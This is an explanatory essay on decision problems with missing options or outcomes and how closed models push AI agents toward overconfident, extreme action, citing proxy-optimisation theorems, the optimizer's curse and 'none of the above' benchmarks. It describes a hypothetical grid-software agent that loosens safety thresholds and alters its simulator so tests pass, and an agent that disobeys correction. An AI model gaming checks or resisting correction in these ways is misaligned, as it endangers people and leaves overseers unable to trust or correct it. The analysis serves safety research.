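# Should Advanced AI Agents Treat Their Options and Outcomes as Complete?

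## Complete and incomplete decision problems

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will bring about. An agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of ends, such as a person, a government department, or software that makes and carries out plans. A decision problem consists of the agent's options, the possible states of the world, the outcome of each option in each state, and the agent's probabilities and utilities. Most of the theory starts from a decision problem that has already been written down. The study of how to choose when that description leaves something out is newer. Economists and computer scientists have worked on it for some time, but philosophers took it up only recently, as Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty*.

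The subject now matters in practice because AI agents built on large language models operate computers and often look up incomplete records before they act, as Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) observe in *ClosureBench*.

### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose an operator tells an AI agent to free 50 gigabytes on a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent lists three options: delete a folder of old experiment files, compress an archive, or clear a cache of temporary files that programs can rebuild. For each option it lists two outcomes: the option frees 50 gigabytes, or it frees less.

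The economist Kenneth Arrow defined a state of the world as a description so complete that anyone who knew it to be true would know the consequence of every action. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, applies this definition by constructing states from a set of actions A and a set of consequences C. Each state assigns one consequence to each action, so the set of states is S = C^A. Three options that can each succeed or fail give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In one state all three work, in another only deletion works, and so on. The states exclude one another and together exhaust the possibilities, so the agent's probabilities for them sum to one.

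Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Suppose freeing the space is worth 100 and failing is worth 0. Compression also ties up the server for hours, which lowers the utility by 10 whether or not it frees the space.

| Option | Probability of freeing 50 GB | Utility if it does | Utility if it does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old experiment files | 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
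| Compress the archive | 0.80 | 90 | −10 | 70 |
| Clear the cache | 0.60 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

To calculate an option's expected utility, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and add the results. Compression has an expected utility of 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × (−10) = 70. Orthodox theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, so the agent deletes the folder.

The best-known defence of this rule comes from theorems about consistency. If an agent's ranking of a rich enough set of options meets certain conditions (for instance, if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z), then the agent ranks options as if by expected utility. But consistency is a modest standard. Steele and Stefánsson point out that someone could be extremely confident that the moon is made of green cheese and still satisfy the probability calculus. Consistency also does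 not require a full list of options and outcomes, so deletion may be a terrible idea even though the disk agent's arithmetic is correct.

### Four things that can be missing

An outcome may be missing from the problem. For example, the folder might hold the only copy of results that a colleague needs, and deletion is hard to undo. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) cites rm, the UNIX delete command, as an irreversible action that can put a previously attainable goal out of reach. If this outcome has a probability of 0.02, taken from the 0.95, and a utility of −10,000, the expected utility of deletion becomes 0.93 × 100 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −107, and deletion changes from the best option to the worst.

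Note that "frees 50 gigabytes" was true in this case too. The bad outcome sat inside a listed one. Steele and Stefánsson call it refinement when an agent comes to split a possibility it already had, and expansion when it adds one that its list did not cover. Which of these has happened can depend on what the agent had silently assumed. Their own example is a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She asks whether the moth will eat the cactus and never asks whether it will become a pest itself. (In Australia in the 1920s the moth did its job. Some other imported predators there turned out badly.)

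A decision problem may leave out an option. The disk agent could ask the colleague or move the folder to cheaper storage, and the conservationist could have used a targeted chemical. The choice can then be poor even if every number in the table is right, because the table omits a better option. The mistake may also go unnoticed, since nothing has to go visibly wrong afterwards.

An agent's set of hypotheses about how the world works may leave out the true one, which makes it a misspecified model. On a UNIX system, for example, deleting a file that a running program holds open frees no space until the program closes it. Suppose a program has the files open, but all the agent's hypotheses assume that deleting them frees space equal to their size, and differ only about that size. The agent's list of outcomes includes "frees less than 50 gigabytes", but the probability it assigns, 0.05, is far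 too low, and measuring the files more carefully will only make it surer of the wrong answer.

Lastly, the agent's utilities may leave out something that its principals, the people it acts for, want. For example, the company may have a duty to keep experiment files for five years. The agent could foresee exactly what deleting them would do and still give the loss no weight, because its utilities cover only gigabytes and hours, so better prediction would not help. Steele and Stefánsson set this kind of gap aside because they take an agent's ends as given.

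These faults are worth distinguishing because they call for different repairs. Inspecting the folder might reveal the irreplaceable results, and a longer search might find the cheaper storage. Deleting one file and checking the free space could expose the problem with open files. To learn of the retention rule, the agent has to consult its principals or some record of what they want. A backup would guard against both losing the results and breaking the rule, but the agent would not learn about either problem by making one.

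### Uncertainty, unawareness and awareness of unawareness

The disk agent is uncertain whether deletion will free enough space. It has conceived of both answers and assigns a probability to each. It is unaware of the possibility that the folder holds the only copy of some data, meaning that it has not conceived of that possibility.

Being unaware of something differs from giving it probability zero. In Steele and Stefánsson's account of the formal theory, a probability function P assigns values to the propositions in an algebra F, a collection that contains the negation of each of its propositions and the conjunction and disjunction of any two. If a proposition lies outside F, P has no value for it. The possibilities in F already take up all of the agent's probability, so none is left for anything outside it.

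Under their test, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists were unaware of the global greenhouse effect because their science gave them no means of conceiving it. A person who knows that jobs affect health but forgets this when choosing a career also counts as unaware of it. Similarly, an AI agent may be able to explain that deleting a file doesn't free disk space while a program has it open, but it is unaware of this if it doesn't consider it when deleting the file. This seems the right test for a theory of choice, since the disk stays full whether the agent lacks the knowledge or fails to use it. But the test blurs a useful difference between forgetting a possibility and facing one that nobody has conceived of, since a checklist can help only with forgetting.

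Awareness of unawareness is knowing that there may be relevant possibilities one has not conceived of, without knowing what they are. For example, the history of technology suggests that a radical new technique will have consequences nobody has thought of yet. Steele and Stefánsson give solar radiation management, a proposed way to reduce climate change, as a present-day case. They grant the objection that an agent can neither check whether it is unaware of something nor become aware of it just by deciding to. But they answer that the agent can still run experiments likely to reveal hidden possibilities, and can plan how to respond if some appear. Awareness of unawareness also shows in behaviour. They cite work by Piermont (2017) on a person who will pay to postpone choosing between plans, even though every plan she can think of is already available, because she expects her awareness to grow.

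A decision problem is closed if the agent treats it as containing every relevant option and outcome. It is open if the agent gives some weight to options or outcomes it has not listed, for instance by including a catch-all outcome for "none of the above".

An agent that suspects gaps in its list also has a reason to listen to people who might see them. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept, and not obstruct, correction or shutdown by an overseer, the person or group entitled to impose it. A corrigible disk agent stops when the operator tells it to, even if deletion still ranks first in its table.

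### Small worlds and the grand world

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book extended expected utility to subjective probabilities, distinguished the "small world" of a decision model from the fully detailed "grand world". Each small-world state covers many grand-world states. For example, the state "deletion works" covers both cases where the deleted folder held junk and cases where it held irreplaceable results.

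Savage thought his theory applied only in small worlds, where the decision-maker can look before she leaps. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory elsewhere. Binmore takes looking to mean working out in advance what one would believe after receiving any possible piece of information, and revising one's snap judgements until they are consistent. Savage did something similar in Paris, when he changed his answers to a puzzle about gambles after the economist Maurice Allais caught him being inconsistent. Nobody can do this for a world too large to survey. *Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds* contrasts a manufacturer designing a tin can, who can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, with one designing a flight control system, whose operating conditions are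 too complex and uncertain to support any such claim.

A model can be exhaustive and still small. Schipper makes this point about the construction C^A, which covers every possibility that the listed actions and consequences can generate, and no others. Adding "frees the space but destroys the only copy" to the disk agent's consequences increases the number of states from 8 to 27. Adding a fourth option as well increases it to 81. Examining the original 8 states would not have revealed the missing consequence or option.

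One unlisted state can also change what counts as a rational choice. Schipper shows this with a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if red is drawn to one that pays $100 if green is drawn, but also prefer "green or blue" to "red or blue" for the same prize. With three states, no probabilities are consistent with both preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than green and the second requires the reverse. A chooser who slightly doubts what the experimenter has said might add a fourth state, represented here by one extra ball that pays out only on the two popular bets. With 30 balls of each colour plus this one, red is worth about $34 against $33 for green, and "green or blue" about $67 against $66 for "red or blue", so both popular choices maximise expected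 value. An observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether the chooser had the extra state in mind.

### What an absence from the record means

Database designers face a narrower version of the same question when they decide what to conclude from a record that does not mention something. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes the two standard policies. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever is neither stated nor derivable counts as false. If an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, then it does not. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is unknown. Reiter favored the closed-world assumption because false statements so outnumber true ones that nobody could write them all down, but he acknowledged that it presumes total knowledge of the domain.

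Neither policy works well everywhere. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a small set of facts about Marie Curie that omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Closure gives a correct "no" to the question of whether she was an Australian citizen, but a false "no" to whether she won the chemistry prize. The open-world policy avoids this error, but it never gives "no" as an answer. Razniewski and colleagues consider closure reasonable for a company's list of its employees and unreasonable for most knowledge gathered from the web.

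The local closed-world assumption treats a statement missing from the record as false only where the record is known to be complete. Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate it with a request to deploy software. The record shows that the software passed its tests but doesn't mention approval. If the list of approvals is known to be complete, the software has not been approved and the agent should refuse. Otherwise the agent should ask.

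Sometimes an agent can establish this kind of completeness instead of assuming it. Golden and colleagues built a UNIX agent that kept a separate record of where its information was complete. After running ls -a, a command that lists every file in a directory, the agent could infer that the directory contained no other files. It could also lose complete knowledge. Once it compressed a file, for example, it no longer knew the lengths of all the files in the directory. By running ls -a, the disk agent could learn everything the folder contains, but not who needs it.

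An open-world policy differs from an open decision problem. The policy keeps an agent from answering "no" too quickly, but only to questions the agent can express. If the agent's vocabulary has no term for "only copy", it can't ask whether something is the only copy, so it gets neither "false" nor "unknown" as an answer.

### Acting as if a list were complete

Every agent has to stop listing options and outcomes at some point. Laskey and Lehner (1994) write in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds* that practical reasoning requires models that confine attention to a restricted set of propositions. So an agent can calculate with a closed table without believing that the table is complete. It may have run out of time, or judged that further search was unlikely to be worth the effort.

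In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the problem at hand to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and one can rely on the argument without treating it as proof. Binmore, drawing on Herbert Simon's work on limited computing capacity, describes how an agent does this over time. The agent explores likely events in more depth than unlikely ones, and thinks again when something happens whose implications it had not worked through.

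An agent that believes its table is complete and one that only uses the table as a working policy can take the same first step but act differently afterward. If the disk agent believes its table, it has no reason to make a backup, which takes time and protects against nothing listed, or to investigate an odd error message during compression. If it is only using the table, it has a reason to make the backup, and to stop and look again when the error message appears. Looking again is most useful while the action can still be undone. The agent can unpack an archive it has compressed, but it may not be able to recover a folder it has deleted without a backup.

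## How a closed model leads to overconfident and extreme action

Treating an incomplete table as complete does not always end badly. The folder may really hold junk, in which case the disk agent deletes it and nobody finds out that it took a risk. But the errors of a closed model are biased in ways that tend to make the agent more confident than its evidence warrants and push it towards the most extreme actions available to it.

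### Learning among false hypotheses

To update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, an agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero. A hypothesis the agent has not thought of also gets no probability, so the ones it has thought of keep all the probability even if they all fit the evidence badly.

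Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7. The agent initially thinks these are equally likely, then sees 50 heads and 50 tails. The probability of this sequence is 0.4^50 × 0.6^50 under the first hypothesis and 0.7^50 × 0.3^50 under the second. The ratio of the first to the second is (0.24/0.21)^50, or about 794, so the agent is now 99.9% sure that the coin favours tails, even though exactly half the tosses were heads. Another hundred tosses with the same split would raise the odds to about 630,000 to 1.

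The calculation is correct, because 0.4 is closer to the truth than 0.7 and the evidence does favour it. The mistake is to read the odds between two candidates as confidence that one of them is right. The sequence is 7.7 times as likely from a fair coin as from the 0.4 coin, and the agent would have taken this into account if it had given "fair" even a small initial probability. An agent that starts with 1% on "fair" and divides the rest equally between 0.4 and 0.7 reaches about 13% for "fair" after the same hundred tosses, 54% after 200 and 99% after 400.

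The agent could also notice that 0.4 fits badly. If the coin landed heads 40% of the time, 50 or more heads in 100 tosses would occur less than 3% of the time, and 500 or more in 1,000 almost never. But Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so the agent must check separately whether the best one fits the data. An agent that is sure one of its two hypotheses is true will skip that check and attribute an odd result to chance.

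The agent acts on this false confidence. At even money, it expects to win 20 cents on every dollar it bets on tails, when it should expect to break even. If the house takes 5 cents of each dollar staked, the agent will keep betting and lose money on average.

### Questions that look worthless

In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected utility of choosing after receiving it, minus the expected utility of choosing now. If the information could not change the choice, its value is zero.

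Before the first toss, learning the coin's bias was worth 20 cents to the agent if it could then make one even-money bet of a dollar on either side. After a hundred tosses, learning the bias is worth a tenth of a cent, because the agent thinks it already knows it. An answer that could only reveal something outside the model cannot change any number inside it, so the agent gives that answer no value and would turn it down if it cost anything.

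The disk agent's table gives deletion an expected utility of 95 and compression 70. A test of whether deletion would free enough space would be worth 3.5 to the agent, because the agent could compress the archive instead in the 5% of cases where deletion would fall short. Asking the colleague whether the folder holds the only copy of anything would be worth nothing to the agent, because the answer doesn't affect any outcome in the table.

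The missing outcome has a probability of 0.02 and a utility of −10,000. An agent that knew of the danger but could not ask would compress the archive, for a utility of 70. If it could ask, and the colleague answered reliably, it would delete the folder when that was safe and compress the archive otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.93 × 100 + 0.02 × 70 = 94.4. Asking is therefore worth 24.4, about seven times as much as the test that the closed agent would have chosen to run. Compared with deleting without asking (−107), as the closed agent does, asking is worth about 201.

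An agent's table of options and outcomes gives it no reason to ask about what the table omits, though the agent may still ask out of habit or because its instructions tell it to. Such an omission can also make a correction look like a mistake, and an agent whose model of its overseer's preferences lacks a feature may disobey for that reason.

### Trading away what the objective leaves out

A closed model can do harm even when the agent predicts everything correctly. Suppose the agent has 10 units of a resource to divide between x and y. The true value of a division is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The best division is (5, 5), worth 4.47. But if the agent's objective contains only √x, it chooses (10, 0), worth 3.16. The objective doesn't penalize y, but every unit given to y leaves one less for x.

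The damage depends on how far the agent goes. Moving from (5, 5) to (9, 1) lowers the true value only from 4.47 to 4. Moving the last unit lowers it by another 0.84, nearly two thirds of the total loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a constraint limits how much of them there can be at once. The person gives a robot a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the person wants that includes only some of these attributes. The objective rises with each attribute it includes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it will go. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could score better by reducing it slightly and using what this frees to increase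 an included one.

The lowest possible value might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. It requires compactness, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough, with some technical conditions. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy ends below that level if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any proxy that omits at least one attribute, whatever method the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising any two of these raises total utility for a while, but eventually leaves it lower than at the start.

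The theorem's implications are easy to overstate. In the square-root example, neither x nor y can go below zero, and that floor limits the damage. If the agent starts from (2, 2), worth 2.83, it still ends at 3.16, which is an improvement. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem shows only that a proxy would do great harm if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, though surely optimising a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

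Neth proposes two other conditions. The first is that every one of the best feasible states keeps some unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result, though it may still beat doing nothing. The second, stronger condition is that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and any feasible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The square-root example meets the stronger condition if the agent starts from (3, 3), worth 3.46, because no division with y at zero is worth more than 3.16. It fails the condition if the agent starts from (2, 2). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related point about reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy and badly on the true objective. It notes that a proxy counts as "hackable" if it ever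 ranks a worse policy above a better one, which does not settle whether maximising it does good or harm.

If the agent could hold unmentioned features constant, the problem would go away. From (3, 3) it would move to (7, 3), worth 4.38, which is close to the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But they concede that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes unchanged.

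Listing every feature does not solve the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose objective rises with everything humans care about, but trades these things off at the wrong rates. An outcome is efficient if no feature can rise without another falling. They prove that for any efficient outcome, including the one humans like least, some objective of this kind leads to it. In the square-root example, that outcome can be (10, 0), and a surprisingly small error in the objective is enough to produce it.

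| What the agent maximises | What it chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | (5, 5) | 4.47 |
| 3√x + √y | (9, 1) | 4.00 |
| 1.01x + y | (10, 0) | 3.16 |
| √x | (10, 0) | 3.16 |

An agent that maximises 1.01x + y gives the two features nearly equal weight, but it ignores diminishing returns, so it does as badly as an agent that leaves y out. An agent that overvalues x threefold but allows for diminishing returns does much better. Cross and colleagues show only that such damaging objectives exist, and they leave open how likely training is to produce one.

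In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information a designer must supply to make a fixed objective, one that scores only outcomes, safe for a very capable agent to pursue. Their lower bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second is one divided by the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, because the designer has to cover many outcomes if each is rarely attainable.

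How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale that runs up to 1, maximising an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and a given outcome is attainable one time in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues think acceptable outcomes are vastly rarer than this, which would make the bound prohibitive. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is hard to accept. But Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that the bound may stay just as high.

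### Picking the highest estimate

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that option, even if its estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose 100 options are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The agent will pick the option with the largest error in its favour, which it will overestimate by about 2.5 on average.

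With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. It is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 if they are three apart. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 for the last two cases, so the disappointment is larger than they first thought and shrinks more slowly as the options diverge.

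The curse also leads the agent to favour options that it understands poorly. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. One bidder estimates its value perfectly and wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. By the same arithmetic, an agent that compares ten equally good plans and has an exact estimate for only one will nearly always choose one of the other nine.

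The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions a standard remedy, the hierarchical Bayesian analysis used by Smith and Winkler, which in effect pulls each estimate towards the average of the group. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of one, for example, an option that scores 3 points above average is probably only 1.5 points better than average. An agent that corrects its estimates in this way does not, on average, overestimate the option it chooses, however many options it compares. But the agent has to know how large its errors are, and a closed model does not include errors that come from what it omits. The disk agent can allow for misjudging the size of the folder, but adjusting its estimate of gigabytes does not account for the loss of the only copy.

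*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the curse in AI systems that revise their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instructions, tried them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one. Hu and Tang then compared the final score with performance on 600 questions that played no part in the selection. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

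Most of the proposed changes were also harmful. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the setting. A larger test set led to better final instructions on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably help. More careful measurement therefore reduced overconfidence more than it improved the choice of instructions. Hu and Tang mostly used small models, so the effects may differ in size in the strongest current systems, but any system that keeps the best of several noisy scores faces the same bias.

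### Why wider search makes an omission matter more

The largest random error grows slowly with the number of options. If the errors for N options follow a standard normal distribution, the largest is on average at most √(2 ln N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard bound to analyze AI systems that pick the best of many answers. Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises the average largest error only from about 2.5 to 3.9.

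An omission can behave quite differently. Suppose one option in a thousand has a flaw that the model cannot represent and that makes the option look better than every sound one. An agent that compares 10 options has about a 1% chance of choosing a flawed one. With the same model, the chance rises to about 10% for 100 options, 63% for 1,000, and over 99% for 5,000.

This depends on the flaw making an option look good. If flaws were unrelated to how options score, the winner would have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, however many options the agent compared. But flaws are often related to scores because, as the square-root example illustrates, sacrificing something the objective omits frees resources for what it includes. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø model a similar case, in which breeding cobras is a cheap way to collect a bounty on dead ones.

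Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent can reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and can alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. Under their assumptions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and it is competence that makes an agent dangerous. They also prove that an agent with suitably limited capability can do better than an uninformed one, even when the designer has supplied only a little information.

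An agent can choose a disastrous action because it misjudges a single option. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that sets two railway switches as two trains approach. Humans rate letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning one or the other at 0.7 and 0.4, and turning both, which makes them crash, at 0. The agent agrees on the first three options but rates the crash at 1.0. It would choose correctly if it considered only those three, but it considers all four and chooses the crash. Twenty switches have about a million possible settings, and if humans regard none of them as perfect, only agreement on every setting rules out this kind of error.

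A model's good record on past data does not prevent this if the optimiser picks options that are rare in those data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model of a treatment's effect is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data from randomly assigned treatments. An optimiser using the model picks the most extreme treatment, where data are sparse and the straight line is wrong, and the treatment achieves nothing. The model is still accurate on average because few of the data come from that region.

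Wider search can help. It might have led the disk agent to the cheaper storage, which was better than anything on its list. Wider search becomes a problem when the agent adds options but keeps the same list of outcomes, or of things worth caring about.

### When a closed model does no harm

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, worked out conditions under which an agent with a partial list makes the same choices, among the options it knows, as it would with a full one. They divide the world into the facts and choices the agent has listed and those it has not. Let u_r be the utility of the listed part and u_u the utility of the unlisted part. Total utility has to take the form

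u = u_r + u_u + k·u_r·u_u,

where k is a constant and both 1 + k·u_r and 1 + k·u_u are always positive. The listed and unlisted facts about the world must also be statistically independent. If k is zero, utilities simply add up, and independence is unnecessary.

The disk agent's problem does not meet the condition on the form of the utility, because an unlisted fact interacts with a listed choice. Whether the folder holds the only copy of its files matters only if the agent deletes the folder.

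Independence can fail in less obvious ways. Suppose a homeowner has a 10% chance of losing $100,000 in a flood. Her utility is 1 − e^(−c), where c is her money in units of $100,000. This is a standard way to represent risk aversion, and it fits Grant and Quiggin's formula with k = −1. Considering the house alone, she would pay up to about $15,900 for full insurance. Now suppose she could also lose $100,000 in wages, which she has not considered. If that loss is independent of the flood, $15,900 is still the right limit. But if she would lose the wages because the same flood closed her employer, she should be willing to pay up to about $33,500. If she relies on her small model, she will refuse a $20,000 policy that she should buy.

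Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". When they hold, telling the agent about more possibilities adds to its computing burden without changing any of its decisions. Otherwise, doing so may help. The agent cannot check the conditions using its own list of possibilities, because they concern what the list leaves out, so it has to rely on rougher signs.

Familiarity is one of them. If an agent has taken an action many times and recorded the overall results, the record includes the effects of factors the agent never modelled. But it takes a long record to rule out a rare harm. Deletion stops being the disk agent's best option once the chance of destroying an only copy exceeds about 0.25%. The agent would need about 1,200 harmless deletions in a row to rule out a risk that large with 95% confidence. Those deletions would also have to be of similar folders, and somebody would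 have to notice if one went wrong. Familiarity doesn't help the coin agent, because more experience only makes it more confident in its error.

Low stakes limit the harm if they really are low, but an agent usually estimates the stakes from its own model. The worst outcome in the disk agent's table is −10, and the table omits an outcome of −10,000. A limit that does not depend on the table is much better evidence that little can go wrong. For example, the agent's account might have no permission to delete anything outside a temporary folder. Small losses can also add up when many copies of a system make the same mistake, and Neth cites the scale of deployment as a reason to worry more about proxies used by AI than about those used by one person.

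If an action is reversible, the agent can undo outcomes it did not foresee. Suppose making a backup reduces utility by 5, and restoring the files leaves the disk full, with a utility of 0. In the agent's table, the backup lowers the value of deletion from 95 to 90. With the missing outcome included, it raises the value from −107 to 88. But somebody has to notice the problem while the files can still be restored. That is harder when the objective is incomplete, because the agent will take the result for a success. Neth notes that the harm from optimising a proxy may also be delayed, or hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

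Finally, an omission that changes every option's value equally leaves their ranking unchanged. If each of the disk agent's three options also had an unlisted loss of 50, deletion would still rank first. But doing nothing is usually an option too, and it may not share that loss. Similarly, in Hu and Tang's experiments, all the new instructions in a round are compared with the same current version, so an error in its score shifts all their measured gains equally. Their ranking stays the same, but the agent may be wrong about whether to replace the current version at all. A loss that is the same under every option can also change the options' values by different amounts. The homeowner would lose the same wages in a flood with or without insurance, yet that loss more than doubles what she should pay for insurance.

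## What current AI models do when the right answer is not listed

The disk agent is imaginary, so its mistakes show what a closed table can lead to, but not how often real systems act on one. A simple way to test a real model is to delete the right answer from a multiple-choice question and see whether the model rejects the remaining options.

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Scores typically fell by 30 to 50% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. DeepSeek-V3, one of the better performers, dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores barely changed when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option, so the phrase alone did not cause the drop. People also find such questions harder. The paper cites research in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none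 of the above" was the right answer.

The loss was smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a solver can calculate the answer to a maths problem before looking for it in the list, but has to compare the options in a business ethics question. One option will always seem best in such a comparison, even if all of them are bad.

### Not knowing the answer and not noticing its absence

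Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, tested eight models on photographs of crops, weeds, pests and diseased plants. They have since updated the study with 2026 models. Each multiple-choice question listed up to four classes, then "None of the above" and "I don't know". The true class was missing from 30% of the questions. When the wrong options in these questions were plausible, such as other diseases of the same crop, the models chose one of them 31.8 to 60.2% of the time, depending on the model. Five of the eight did so more often than they chose "None of the above". No model answered "I don't know" more than 8.4% of the time, and the models used it about as often when the true class was listed as when it was missing.

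These figures combine two failings, not knowing the right answer and not noticing that it is missing. No model got more than 55% of the multiple-choice questions right, so a model that picked the wrong disease may not have recognised the right one even if it had been listed.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, separated the two failings. They ran each model several times on 1,118 maths questions with ten options each and recorded which questions it solved every time. Then they deleted the right option and told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. They also told it that a right answer would score 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. The last column of the table covers only the questions that the model had reliably solved.

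| Model | Correct when the answer is listed | Picks a wrong option when it is deleted | The same, on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last two columns have similar values, so lack of knowledge explains few of the wrong choices here. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a wrong option for nearly one in five of the problems it could solve every time.

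The size of the penalty had almost no effect on how often GPT-5-mini picked wrong options. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 20%. The threshold is 11% with a penalty of half a point and 33% with a penalty of two points. A model that guesses only when doing so raises its expected score should therefore guess less as the penalty rises. GPT-5-mini picked wrong options for 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of its reliably solved questions at penalties of half a point, one point and two points. Either it already gave its wrong choices a high probability of being right, or it did not take the scoring into account.

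The wording of the instructions mattered more. When the prompt gave the penalty but did not mention that all the options might be invalid, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate on reliably solved questions rose from 9% to 31%.

GPT-5-mini did much worse outside mathematics. On 340 four-option questions from a range of subjects, it picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time after the right one was removed, though it had answered 94% of the original questions correctly. Kim and Jung caution that the two question sets differ in more than subject matter. It is also harder outside mathematics to be certain that none of the remaining options is partly right.

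### Plausible alternatives

A model's ability to reject a list depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options look. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models": TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. These models return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. The probabilities sum to one, so the format is a closed decision problem unless somebody adds a "none of the above" choice.

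Munot tested models on lists where the only right choice was "none of the above". When the other choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked "none of the above" in 93 to 100% of the lists they answered. When the other choices were passages that came with the question but did not support its answer, the models picked it in 79 to 88%. The hardest lists gave the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and offered ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, none of which had been violated. On these lists, Jev picked "none of the above" in 37% of cases, GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 17% and Liquid d1 in 7%.

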